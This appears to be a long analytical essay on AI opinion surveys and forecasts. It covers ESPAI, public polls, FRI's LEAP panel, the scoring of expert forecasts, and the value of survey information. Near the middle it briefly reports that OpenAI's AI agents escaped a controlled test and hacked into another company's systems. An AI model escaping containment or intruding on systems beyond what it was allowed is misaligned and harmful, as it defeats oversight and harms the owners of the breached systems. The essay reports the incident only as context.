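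The rise is also hard to generalize, because the audience chose to attend, and people who would never attend such a talk might find it unconvincing. Of the 129 people who took the first survey, 40 don't appear in the matched results, and some of them may have dropped out because the talk didn't convince them. In Field's experiment with machine-learning researchers, short written warnings hardly changed anyone's opinion, but the two results don't conflict, because the people, the length of exposure and the format all differed.

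The event also shows how easily comparing different groups can produce a false trend. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk in 2026, 93% of the matched participants agreed with the same statement. A chart with both figures under the title "Harvard" would appear to show a large change of opinion, but only four of the 89 participants were undergraduates.

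### Old answers in new headlines

A survey result describes opinion when people answered, but readers may easily take it for opinion on the day of publication. Researchers answered ESPAI in December 2024, about 19 months before the first incident of summer 2026. Their answers appeared in September 2026, a month full of warnings about AI, so a reader could have wrongly concluded that the warnings had doubled the researchers' median.

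Portfolio mentions that the data were more than 18 months old, but adds that this doesn't reduce their significance. That is true of the claim that many researchers were already worried in 2024, but not of the claim that researchers now expect HLMI in 2042. The expected date fell by five years between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which were 14 months apart. At that rate, it would have reached about 2034 or 2035 by September 2026. Nobody knows whether it did, but 2042 is quite possibly off by several years.

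AI Impacts could shorten the delay by publishing a table of results within weeks of each survey and the full analysis later. Early tables may contain mistakes, such as answers from people invited by accident, but these can be corrected. Every result should appear next to the date when people answered.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In early September, a researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term. To show that such events changed opinion, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly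 before and after them, and again some months later.

Reuters/Ipsos first asked in March whether AI has a positive or negative impact on society. The share who said negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. If the August sample was the same size, the margin of error for the change is 3.8 points, so the 3-point rise may be due to chance.

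The 39% was also the highest figure since March. But if Reuters/Ipsos had asked every month and opinion had not changed, the latest of the seven polls would still have had a one-in-seven chance of showing the highest figure.

In the same poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed reports that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain the result. Some may have become more worried without changing their answer, since a person who already thought AI harmful in August could only give the same answer in September.

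Other evidence suggests that opinion of AI was already worsening before the September warnings. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported in late July on a Bentley University and Gallup survey in which nearly four in ten US adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year before. A change of about eight points is larger than the margin of error for the difference between two random samples of 300 or more people. A pollster who compared 2025 with late September 2026 would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the warnings.

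Even this earlier rise depends on which question was asked. In Pew's surveys, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2026, the same share as in 2023. Pew's next survey will be a better test of whether opinion has changed than most of the September polls, because Pew has years of earlier answers to the same question.

Several pollsters first asked their questions after the warnings had begun. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, taken from 13 to 15 September, in which 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a YouGov survey from the following days, in which most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. In an AP-NORC poll later that month, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for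 the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. These polls show widespread concern in September, but they can't show that it had grown without earlier answers to the same questions.

Joining different polls to fill the gap would be a mistake. In October, The Pulse of NH reported that 57% of Americans called AI bad for society in a poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 18 points more than the 39% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll a few weeks earlier. But half the respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or gave no answer, while almost everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad. Among people who took a side, the negative share was 78% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 58% in the ABC poll, so the same two polls could be read as showing either a rise or a large fall.

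The polls don't establish that the summer's incidents or September's warnings changed American opinion, let alone permanently, but they don't rule it out. A real rise of two or three points in September would be hard to distinguish from chance in the Reuters/Ipsos series. There is even less evidence about researchers' opinions, because Cybernews surveyed them only after the events and AI Impacts has published nothing newer than December 2024.

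### What frequent waves gain and cost

A pollster who can afford 12,000 interviews a year could run one yearly survey or twelve monthly polls of 1,000. The yearly survey has a margin of error of 0.9 points, but it can't show whether opinion changed gradually or in the week after an incident. The monthly polls can show when a large change happened, but each has a margin of 3.1 points, and a change from one month to the next has a margin of 4.4. If an event happens in the middle of the year, combining the six polls before it and the six after it reduces the margin for the change to 1.8 points. The monthly polls also show whether opinion was already moving before the event and whether it moved back.

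Frequent waves produce more false alarms, however. If each of twelve independent comparisons has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" change when nothing has happened, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

This is only approximate, because comparisons between neighbouring months share a poll and so aren't independent. But a newspaper that reports every monthly movement will almost certainly report some that are only noise. Pollsters can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which comparisons to make and by showing the whole series instead of just the latest change.

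Twelve surveys also cost more to prepare and analyse than one, and people in a panel may get tired of answering repeatedly. AI researchers are particularly difficult to survey this often, because ESPAI's list has only about 20,000 names and the response rate has fallen in every round. Inviting all of them every month would probably make it fall faster.

AI Impacts could instead divide the list at random into four parts and invite one part each quarter. Each researcher would still get one invitation a year, and total payments would be about the same. At a response rate of 10%, each quarter would bring about 500 responses, giving a margin of error of 4.4 points for a question that everyone answers. The general extinction question currently goes to only half the respondents, so its margin would be about 6.2 points. That is too imprecise to detect, between one quarter and the next, a change like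 the one from 2023 to 2024, but it would have been enough to show whether researchers' answers jumped by ten or fifteen points after the summer of 2026.

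## Are experts' answers evidence about AI or only about experts?

If AI Impacts surveyed researchers again and they now expected HLMI (machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people) in 2034, this would show that their opinion had changed, but not necessarily that HLMI had come any closer.

Grace and colleagues treat the answers as rough but useful forecasts that readers should combine with other evidence, such as hardware trends, economic analyses and the views of skilled forecasters. Researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, and the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of them are poor.

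Grace also argues that the survey is useful even if its answers are badly wrong, because they would still refute the claim that nobody in AI is worried. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, she says the answers are a reason to investigate the danger urgently, more than a reason to act on the exact percentages. She adds that governments can't decide whether to rush or regulate a technology without relying on somebody's guess about its harms and benefits.

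Critics object that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting AI's future. An engineer who designs car engines has no special insight into how many people will die on the roads in 2060, and building AI may likewise give researchers no skill at predicting its effects on the world. A median answer of 10% would then be evidence of researchers' mood and very little evidence of the danger. Geoffrey Hinton seems to see merit in both sides. In September 2026 he said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and then that 10% was not unreasonable, according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

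The survey answers partly support the critics. Researchers' dates for HLMI are so far apart that most must be badly wrong, yet in 2023 only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher about the date. Researchers also disagreed about the past. When AI Impacts asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much funding, data or other inputs, the estimates for each input varied widely. But a group can be more accurate than its members, so we also have to check its forecasts against events.

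### Milestones that came early and late

Researchers surveyed in the 2016 ESPAI round gave AI an even chance of playing poker well enough to win the World Series by about 2020, folding laundry by about 2022, and writing a high-school essay that would get a high grade by 2026. The poker forecast was about right, since a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Chatbots could write such an essay by early 2023, about three years ahead of the forecast. Laundry took longer than expected, and in October 2023 researchers still listed it among the tasks AI would probably manage within the next ten years.

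The 2022 round seems to have gone out of date quickly. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* complained that researchers had predicted that several milestones were about five years away, but ChatGPT reached some within months and AI had passed at least one before the results came out.

In 2023, researchers expected AI to be able to build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model by 2028. The coding agents on sale in 2026 can probably already do both. The researchers also expected that AI would not prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals until about 2045. Less than two years after that forecast, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contest problems are much easier than research, so this didn't meet the milestone, but 2045 already looks too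 late.

A single milestone arriving early or late doesn't refute a probabilistic forecast. If researchers give several milestones an even chance of arriving by 2026, about half should arrive later. Judging how well researchers forecast requires scoring many forecasts together.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities did this for 32 of the 2016 milestones. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, counted about nine that researchers had expected by then, and judged that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes:

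B = [ (p₁ − o₁)² + … + (p_N − o_N)² ] / N,

where p is the probability given to a milestone and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who said 90% about something that happened would score 0.01 for it, and one who said 10% would score 0.81.

The table compares the researchers' score of 0.19 with some alternatives. All the figures are Levermore's except the fourth, which follows from the formula.

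| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' median answers | 0.19 |
| The same, with every milestone taking 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| The same, with every milestone arriving 1.5 times as fast | 0.26 |
| 31% for every milestone, the share that actually happened | 0.21 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |
| The researchers' answers, shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Shuffling the answers makes the score much worse, so researchers had some idea which tasks would come first. They also judged the overall pace about right. But someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and only guessed the share that would be met would have done almost as well. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than researchers expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly, so the errors partly cancelled out in the total.

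The score depends on his judgement of which milestones had happened, and his 90% range for how many had is 7 to 15. Researchers had forecast when a task would be feasible for a well-resourced laboratory, but he could only count what laboratories had made public. He also rounded many forecasts down instead of estimating the exact probability for 2022, which probably made the researchers look slightly worse. He scored the forecasts in February 2023, so the score leaves out the rapid progress since then.

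Researchers' short-range and long-range forecasts may not be closely connected. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that the 296 researchers in GovAI's 2019 survey expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, but their dates for human-level AI had not changed. Differences in wording make the comparison imperfect. Still, if researchers don't change their long-range forecasts when they change their short-range ones, a good record on short-range forecasts is weaker evidence that the long-range ones are right.

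### Experts against superforecasters

Testing whether AI experts forecast AI better than other people requires asking both groups the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

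On the four AI results it highlights, both groups expected too little, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The figures are the probabilities they had given to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
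| AI's score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts predicted all four results more accurately, which is some evidence against the claim that knowing the technology doesn't help in predicting it. But all four results depend largely on the progress of language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than there turned out to be, so neither was simply pessimistic about technology.

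Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, and perhaps slightly better than predicting no change, but not better than extending the trend. The institute notes that the rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

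### How LEAP works

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), should produce a much longer record. It began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028, with a new set of questions each month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project as a way to map the full range of opinions about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and the reasons for those opinions.

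At its launch the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute seeks out prominent people, whereas AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. The institute weights the public's answers to match the US population, but most of them had been especially engaged participants in earlier research, and weighting may not correct for that.

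Most questions will have answers that people can look up, such as the best score on a named test by the end of 2026. For a few vaguer questions, the panel will vote on what happened, an arrangement that led the institute to misdescribe one result. Panellists also explain their forecasts, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. The institute turns some of their free-text answers into questions for later waves.

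In one early result, computer scientists, who know how AI systems work, predicted much the same future as economists. The institute compared the forecasts of its four kinds of expert in pairs and found a significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. The experts may all read the same news, or technical knowledge may add little to a forecast about work or medicine. The public differed from the experts more, and expected less progress in 71% of the comparisons.

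### Forecasts that events caught up with

In the fourth wave, from November to December 2025, panellists forecast AI's best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

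A reader of that report pointed out that the section had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looks in percentages, although experts had still expected it to take five years.

Much the same happened in the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The questions used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the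 Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

That result passed the public's forecast and came within 20 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left. Experts also gave an even chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. If the record doubled only once a year from May 2026, it would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. Some of the error may have come from misjudging what AI could already do, because companies have models in testing that outsiders haven't measured yet.

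The wave also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined unusually strictly. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

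A headline that says "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the "if". Multiplying the two answers gives

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

as the chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which on a straight line between the published points is about 2057 or 2058. This is approximate, since medians from different questions don't combine exactly.

Panellists have raised their estimates of how important AI will be by 2040. The institute asked about this in its first and eighth waves, using a ten-level scale on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39. It is sensible to revise a forecast when there is news, but a forecaster who expects to raise an estimate next year should raise it now. Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction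 therefore suggest that people are learning too slowly. Two waves are too few to establish this, though the missed benchmark forecasts also suggest it.

### The panel on catastrophe

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered the major risks. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The estimates under slow and rapid AI progress come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the overall ones from Insider.gr:

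| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

These estimates are hard to compare with ESPAI's 10%. LEAP's definition of catastrophe includes events that nine-tenths of humanity would survive, which makes catastrophe more likely than extinction. But the catastrophe has to happen by 2100, and losing control to machines would not count if nobody died.

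The superforecasters' estimates are about half the experts' or less. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts did, which weakens the case for trusting them more because of their records.

The institute asked the panel about benefits in the tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July. The median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Panellists answered before OpenAI disclosed in late July that its models had broken into another company's systems, so none of these waves can show whether the disclosure changed their estimates.

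### From benchmarks to extinction

If LEAP eventually identifies a group of experts who are consistently right about benchmarks, their view of extinction would deserve only a little more attention. Nobody can check whether skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction, because nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

Nor does the absence of a catastrophe settle much. Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% and another puts it at 3%, and an official thinks either is equally likely to be right. If 2030 passes safely, the official's confidence in the first expert should rise to

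0.997 / (0.997 + 0.97) = 50.7%.

The experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, and four years of evidence have done little to show whose are more accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

Forecasting extinction may also take different skills from forecasting benchmark scores. Someone can forecast a benchmark score quite well by extending a line on a graph. A forecast of extinction depends on whether safety methods work on systems that don't exist yet, how governments react to early accidents, and whether rival companies cooperate. AI researchers have no special training in most of this. Even for capabilities, extending a line can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of language models that became much better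 at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as the models got larger. Researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are.

The 2022 tournament offers the only direct evidence on this question. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. So the results give no grounds for dismissing either the worried or the unworried as bad forecasters. With so few questions scored, though, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship.

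There is one route by which errors about benchmarks could matter for estimates of catastrophe. Experts say the danger is greater if progress is rapid. If q is the chance of rapid progress, and progress is otherwise slow, their answers for 2100 imply a total risk of roughly

q × 10% + (1 − q) × 2%.

With q at 20% this is 3.6%, and with q at 60% it is 6.8%. By their own reasoning, experts who have underestimated the speed of progress should probably raise their estimate of the risk. But nobody has tested the 10% and the 2%, and a better forecast of speed will not correct them if both are far too high or too low.

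### What would make the inference stronger

Forecasts of smaller disasters would help, because these are more like the catastrophe and are likely enough to happen while the forecasts are still being checked. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. If such an event occurs, experts give a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies an overall chance of about 16% by that date. Whether one has happened by the early 2030s should provide a little evidence about which group was closer.

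Forecasting questions need exact rules about what counts. Experts gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this, because Anthropic had already released the models, so a forecaster who had predicted tough government action would get no credit despite being broadly right.

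It would also help to choose questions whose answers ought to change people's minds about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute came up with 75 such questions after interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would shift their view of the risk. On average, the questions due for an answer in 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The group was small and its members were predicting their own future changes of mind, but a good record on these questions would be more relevant than one on programming tests.

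ESPAI could contribute more to such a record. Levermore suggests putting the same questions to technical experts, professional forecasters and political pundits, and asking what will have happened by a given date instead of what will be feasible. AI Impacts could also survey the same researchers again, with their consent, and check whether those whose milestone forecasts came true give different estimates of extinction risk from the rest.

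The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament is due to be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

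## When is a survey worth running if no decision depends on it?

A survey can measure opinion accurately and still be a waste of money. By the strict standard of decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, information has value only if at least one possible result would change somebody's choice. For example, even a perfectly accurate poll about licensing has no value to an official who will introduce a licensing law whatever the public thinks.

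### What a survey is worth to one decision-maker

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two programmes. Programme X campaigns for a law requiring AI companies to get licences, and is worth 100 if the public supports licensing and 0 if not. Programme Y trains safety inspectors and is worth 50 either way. The foundation thinks there is a 60% chance that the public supports licensing, so X has an expected value of 60, and without a survey the foundation would choose X.

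With a perfect survey, the foundation would choose X after finding support and Y after finding none. The expected value would be

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80.

The survey therefore adds 20, and the foundation should pay no more than that for it.

Now suppose the survey is right only 80% of the time, whichever view the public holds. Out of 100 such surveys, 56 would show support, and in 48 of these the support would be real, so X remains the better choice. The other 44 would show no support, and 12 of these would be wrong. After such a result X is worth only 12/44 × 100, or about 27, so the foundation switches to Y. The expected value is

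0.48 × 100 + 0.44 × 50 = 70,

which is 10 more than without the survey.

In general, the value of a survey before subtracting its cost is

V = P(r₁)M(r₁) + P(r₂)M(r₂) + … − M₀,

where P(r) is the probability of result r, M(r) is the expected value of the best option after that result, and M₀ is the expected value of the best option without a survey. Small changes to the example can reduce V to nothing:

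| Situation | Without the survey | With the survey | Value of the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect survey | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Survey right 80% of the time | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Survey right 60% of the time | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Perfect survey, but Y is worth 0 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Survey right 80% of the time, but Y is worth 20 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Perfect survey, but the foundation is already 95% sure of support | 95 | 97.5 | 2.5 |

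If Y is worth 0, the foundation has no reason to abandon X, however little support the survey finds. If Y is worth 20, a perfect survey would add 8. A survey that is right 80% of the time would add nothing, because X would be worth 27 after a discouraging result, which is still more than Y. A survey is worth most to someone who is nearly undecided between two good options and would trust the result.

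The same reasoning applies to estimates of extinction risk. A commenter on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either risk should be lowered by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, and extinction would be a loss of 1,000 units. The programme is then worth funding if the risk is above 1%, since 0.01 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 1. A government that raises its estimate from 2% to 17% after reading a survey would have funded the programme anyway. The argument is weaker when the government is deciding how much to spend, because some programmes that are too expensive at 2% are worth funding at 17%.

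### Reasons to run one anyway

Many surveys of opinion about AI were run when no particular decision depended on them. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, said they wanted to clarify what the distribution of opinions "actually is". Their respondents' median estimate was a 50% chance that human-level AI would arrive around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts says it works on "decision-relevant questions", which is a much broader aim than informing one decision.

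One defence is that a published survey can help many people a little. If N people read a result, each has a probability q of making a different choice because of it, and the average gain from a changed choice is g, the expected total benefit is N × q × g. With 10,000 readers, a 1% chance and a gain of $1,500, that comes to $150,000. This defence works only if readers have real choices to make and the survey leads them to make better ones. People can discuss a paper widely, as they did the first one on ESPAI, without doing anything differently.

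Baselines are a stronger reason, because nobody can go back and ask people what they thought last year. Without its 2022 survey of local US officials, GovAI could not have shown in 2023 that those officials' support for regulating AI had risen by 18 points. In October 2026, when industry insiders were warning about AI almost daily, Portfolio used the ESPAI series to show that researchers' fears went back years. A baseline is worth collecting only if someone later repeats the question in the same words and has a use for the difference.

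Surveys can also help people understand their situation before they have specific plans to choose between. Public resistance has limited the use of nuclear power and genetically modified crops in several countries. If AI develops like other technologies, voters may have as much influence over it, and anyone planning AI policy needs some idea of what they will accept. But if progress is fast enough for a few companies and officials to settle the important questions within months, the public may have little say. Surveys are also useful for this purpose only if today's answers are a reasonable guide to how people will react once AI affects them directly. Historians could test this by checking whether early polls about nuclear power and modified crops showed signs of the resistance that followed.

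A survey may correct false beliefs about what other people think. Researchers who worry about AI may say nothing because they expect colleagues to laugh, and those colleagues may be silent for the same reason. An anonymous survey can reveal this without anyone having to speak first. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* had a similar purpose, since its organisers thought experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Collecting signatures is probably much cheaper than paying thousands of respondents, and well-known names may be more persuasive than a percentage. But a survey can estimate how many of the signatories' colleagues disagree, which a list of names can't show. Either method helps only if people were wrong about their colleagues and then hear and believe the result.

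Finally, a survey may turn up something nobody thought to look for. AI Impacts discovered the huge gap between the dates for HLMI (machines doing every task) and full automation of labour only because it asked about both. Open questions leave even more room for surprise. University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers were valuable as insight into what researchers worry about, not as predictions.

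A surprising survey result is of little use if nobody investigates it. AI Impacts has measured the gap between the two dates four times, and researchers would probably learn more from an experiment to find its cause than from a fifth measurement.

### What surveys cost

ESPAI's most visible cost is its payments to respondents, which AI Impacts puts at about $100,000. If all 2,778 respondents in 2023 took their $50, the payments came to nearly $139,000, not counting staff time or the firm that sent out the money. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results thought that the survey, with staff time included, had cost two or three times as much as the average in-depth project at Rethink Priorities, which reportedly costs $70,000 to $100,000.

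Katja Grace of AI Impacts says it has been easy to find funding for these surveys. In June 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to a cryptocurrency exchange, pledged up to $250,000 to repeat the 2016 survey, but the exchange went bankrupt and the fund never paid for it. Grace mentions the easy funding because it makes organisers less likely to skew the results to please a donor. It may also mean that nobody asks who will use the results.

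Surveys also take up respondents' time. At 15 minutes each, the 2023 respondents spent about 690 hours, or 17 working weeks, and were paid $200 an hour. AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses that year, so more than 15,000 people received its messages and didn't take part. If each of them spent one minute in total reading and deleting the announcement, invitation and reminders, that took another 260 hours, worth about $52,000 at the respondents' rate.

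These demands add up when several groups survey the same people. In 2024, AI Impacts, the UCL team and Pew all invited authors of AI research to take surveys. A US-based researcher who had published at a leading conference could have been invited to all three. Fatigue may be one reason ESPAI's response rate has fallen in every round, though AI Impacts also changed whom it invites. If one survey makes researchers less willing to answer the next, it partly harms other research groups, so its organisers have little reason to consider that harm.

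A survey can also take the place of more useful research. With $139,000, AI Impacts could instead pay $500 each to nearly 280 people who ignored the ordinary invitation, which would test non-response bias more directly. Keeping an old question in a questionnaire also leaves less time for new ones.

Scientific American describes a broader complaint from critics that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts society from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The criticism applies only partly to ESPAI, which also asks about everyday harms, but journalists still put its extinction figure in the headlines. An organiser who can foresee such coverage should count it among the survey's effects.

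### Why "it might be useful" is not enough

A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement asked whether the 2023 survey could justify its cost. Another replied that it easily could, because policy decisions about AI involve trillions of dollars and people often cite expert opinion in policy debates. The arithmetic seems to support this. If $1 trillion is at stake, a $139,000 survey pays for itself by improving the outcome by one part in seven million.

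But the same calculation would justify a documentary about AI, or a second survey identical to the first. Almost anything related to a trillion-dollar decision might improve it by one part in seven million, and nobody could measure whether it had. A misleading headline might make the decision worse by as much. The high stakes are a reason to look for good information, but they aren't evidence that this survey provides it or that the money wouldn't do more good elsewhere.

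A claim that a survey will be useful is easier to check if it names a user. For example, a pollster might say that a legislator's office is drafting a licensing bill and would drop it if fewer than 40% of voters supported licensing. The pollster can call the office to ask whether that is true, then call again a year later to find out what happened. "Policymakers may find this useful" can't be checked this way because it is compatible with any outcome.

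The same reply made a better argument, that even if non-response badly distorts the reported share of researchers who fear extinction, it may do less damage to comparisons between questions, such as which tasks researchers expect AI to master first, or between years. A survey that would mislead a journalist might therefore still be useful to a forecaster, which is another reason to know who will use it.

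Strictly speaking, information can't harm a decision-maker who understands it and is free to ignore it. Real users may trust a result too much. In the licensing example, a foundation that obeyed a survey no better than a coin toss would choose X half the time and Y half the time, whatever the public thought. Its expected value would be

0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55,

which is 5 less than if it had never run the survey.

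People may also cite results they don't trust. The commenter who questioned the cost of the 2023 survey admitted citing such results, and saw that they were useful as rhetoric because few readers would check the references. The other commenter called it dishonest to cite work that one thinks provides no evidence. A survey that people use only in this way does not improve their decisions and may mislead their readers.

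### "Half of AI researchers"

In spring 2023, talks, podcasts and newspapers repeated the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from AI. It came from the 2022 round of ESPAI, to which 738 of the 4,271 people invited responded. A random group of 162 respondents estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Of these, 81 answered 10% or more.

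The social media critic Tristan Harris made the figure a main argument of his talk *The AI Dilemma*. The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* recounts that the technology journalist Kara Swisher challenged him about it because only around 150 people had answered the question. "Don't trust one survey," Harris replied. Weeks later he co-wrote a *New York Times* article asking readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it gave a 10% chance of disaster. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* reports that the figure also appeared in his podcast and an NBC interview.

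The claim lost detail each time someone repeated it. Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* quotes Harris's website, which kept the part about failing to control AI but left out disempowerment. The physicist Max Tegmark left out both in *Time*, saying that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. His wording is closer to ESPAI's general question, which another 149 people had answered. Their median answer was 5%, so fewer than half of them said 10% or more. People repeating the claim also changed "respondents who had published at two conferences" to "AI researchers", and some credited the finding to more than 700 academics.

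Sundin also objects to the aeroplane comparison. Nobody knew how to build the kind of AI that the question was about, so in his view asking researchers about its risks was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of jumbo jets. The aeroplane comparison also leaves out that passengers trust engineers partly because of a long record of safe flights and investigated crashes, and AI researchers have no such record for extinction.

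Critics also made the mistake of understating the survey's response rate. Sundin divided the 162 people who answered one question by the 4,271 invited and reported a rate of 4%. The Daily Beast did much the same and reported 3%. But AI Impacts showed that question to a random subset of respondents, so most never saw it. The actual response rate was 17%, which is still low enough to be a concern.

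The survey's weakness was how people came to be in the sample. Techdirt instead objected to turning 81 people into half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members, but a random sample of 162 can estimate a share of a population of any size with a margin of error of about eight points. When AI Impacts repeated the question later in 2023 with about four times as many respondents, 51% answered 10% or more. The "half" that critics attacked therefore held up among respondents, although the rest of the claim was worded wrongly.

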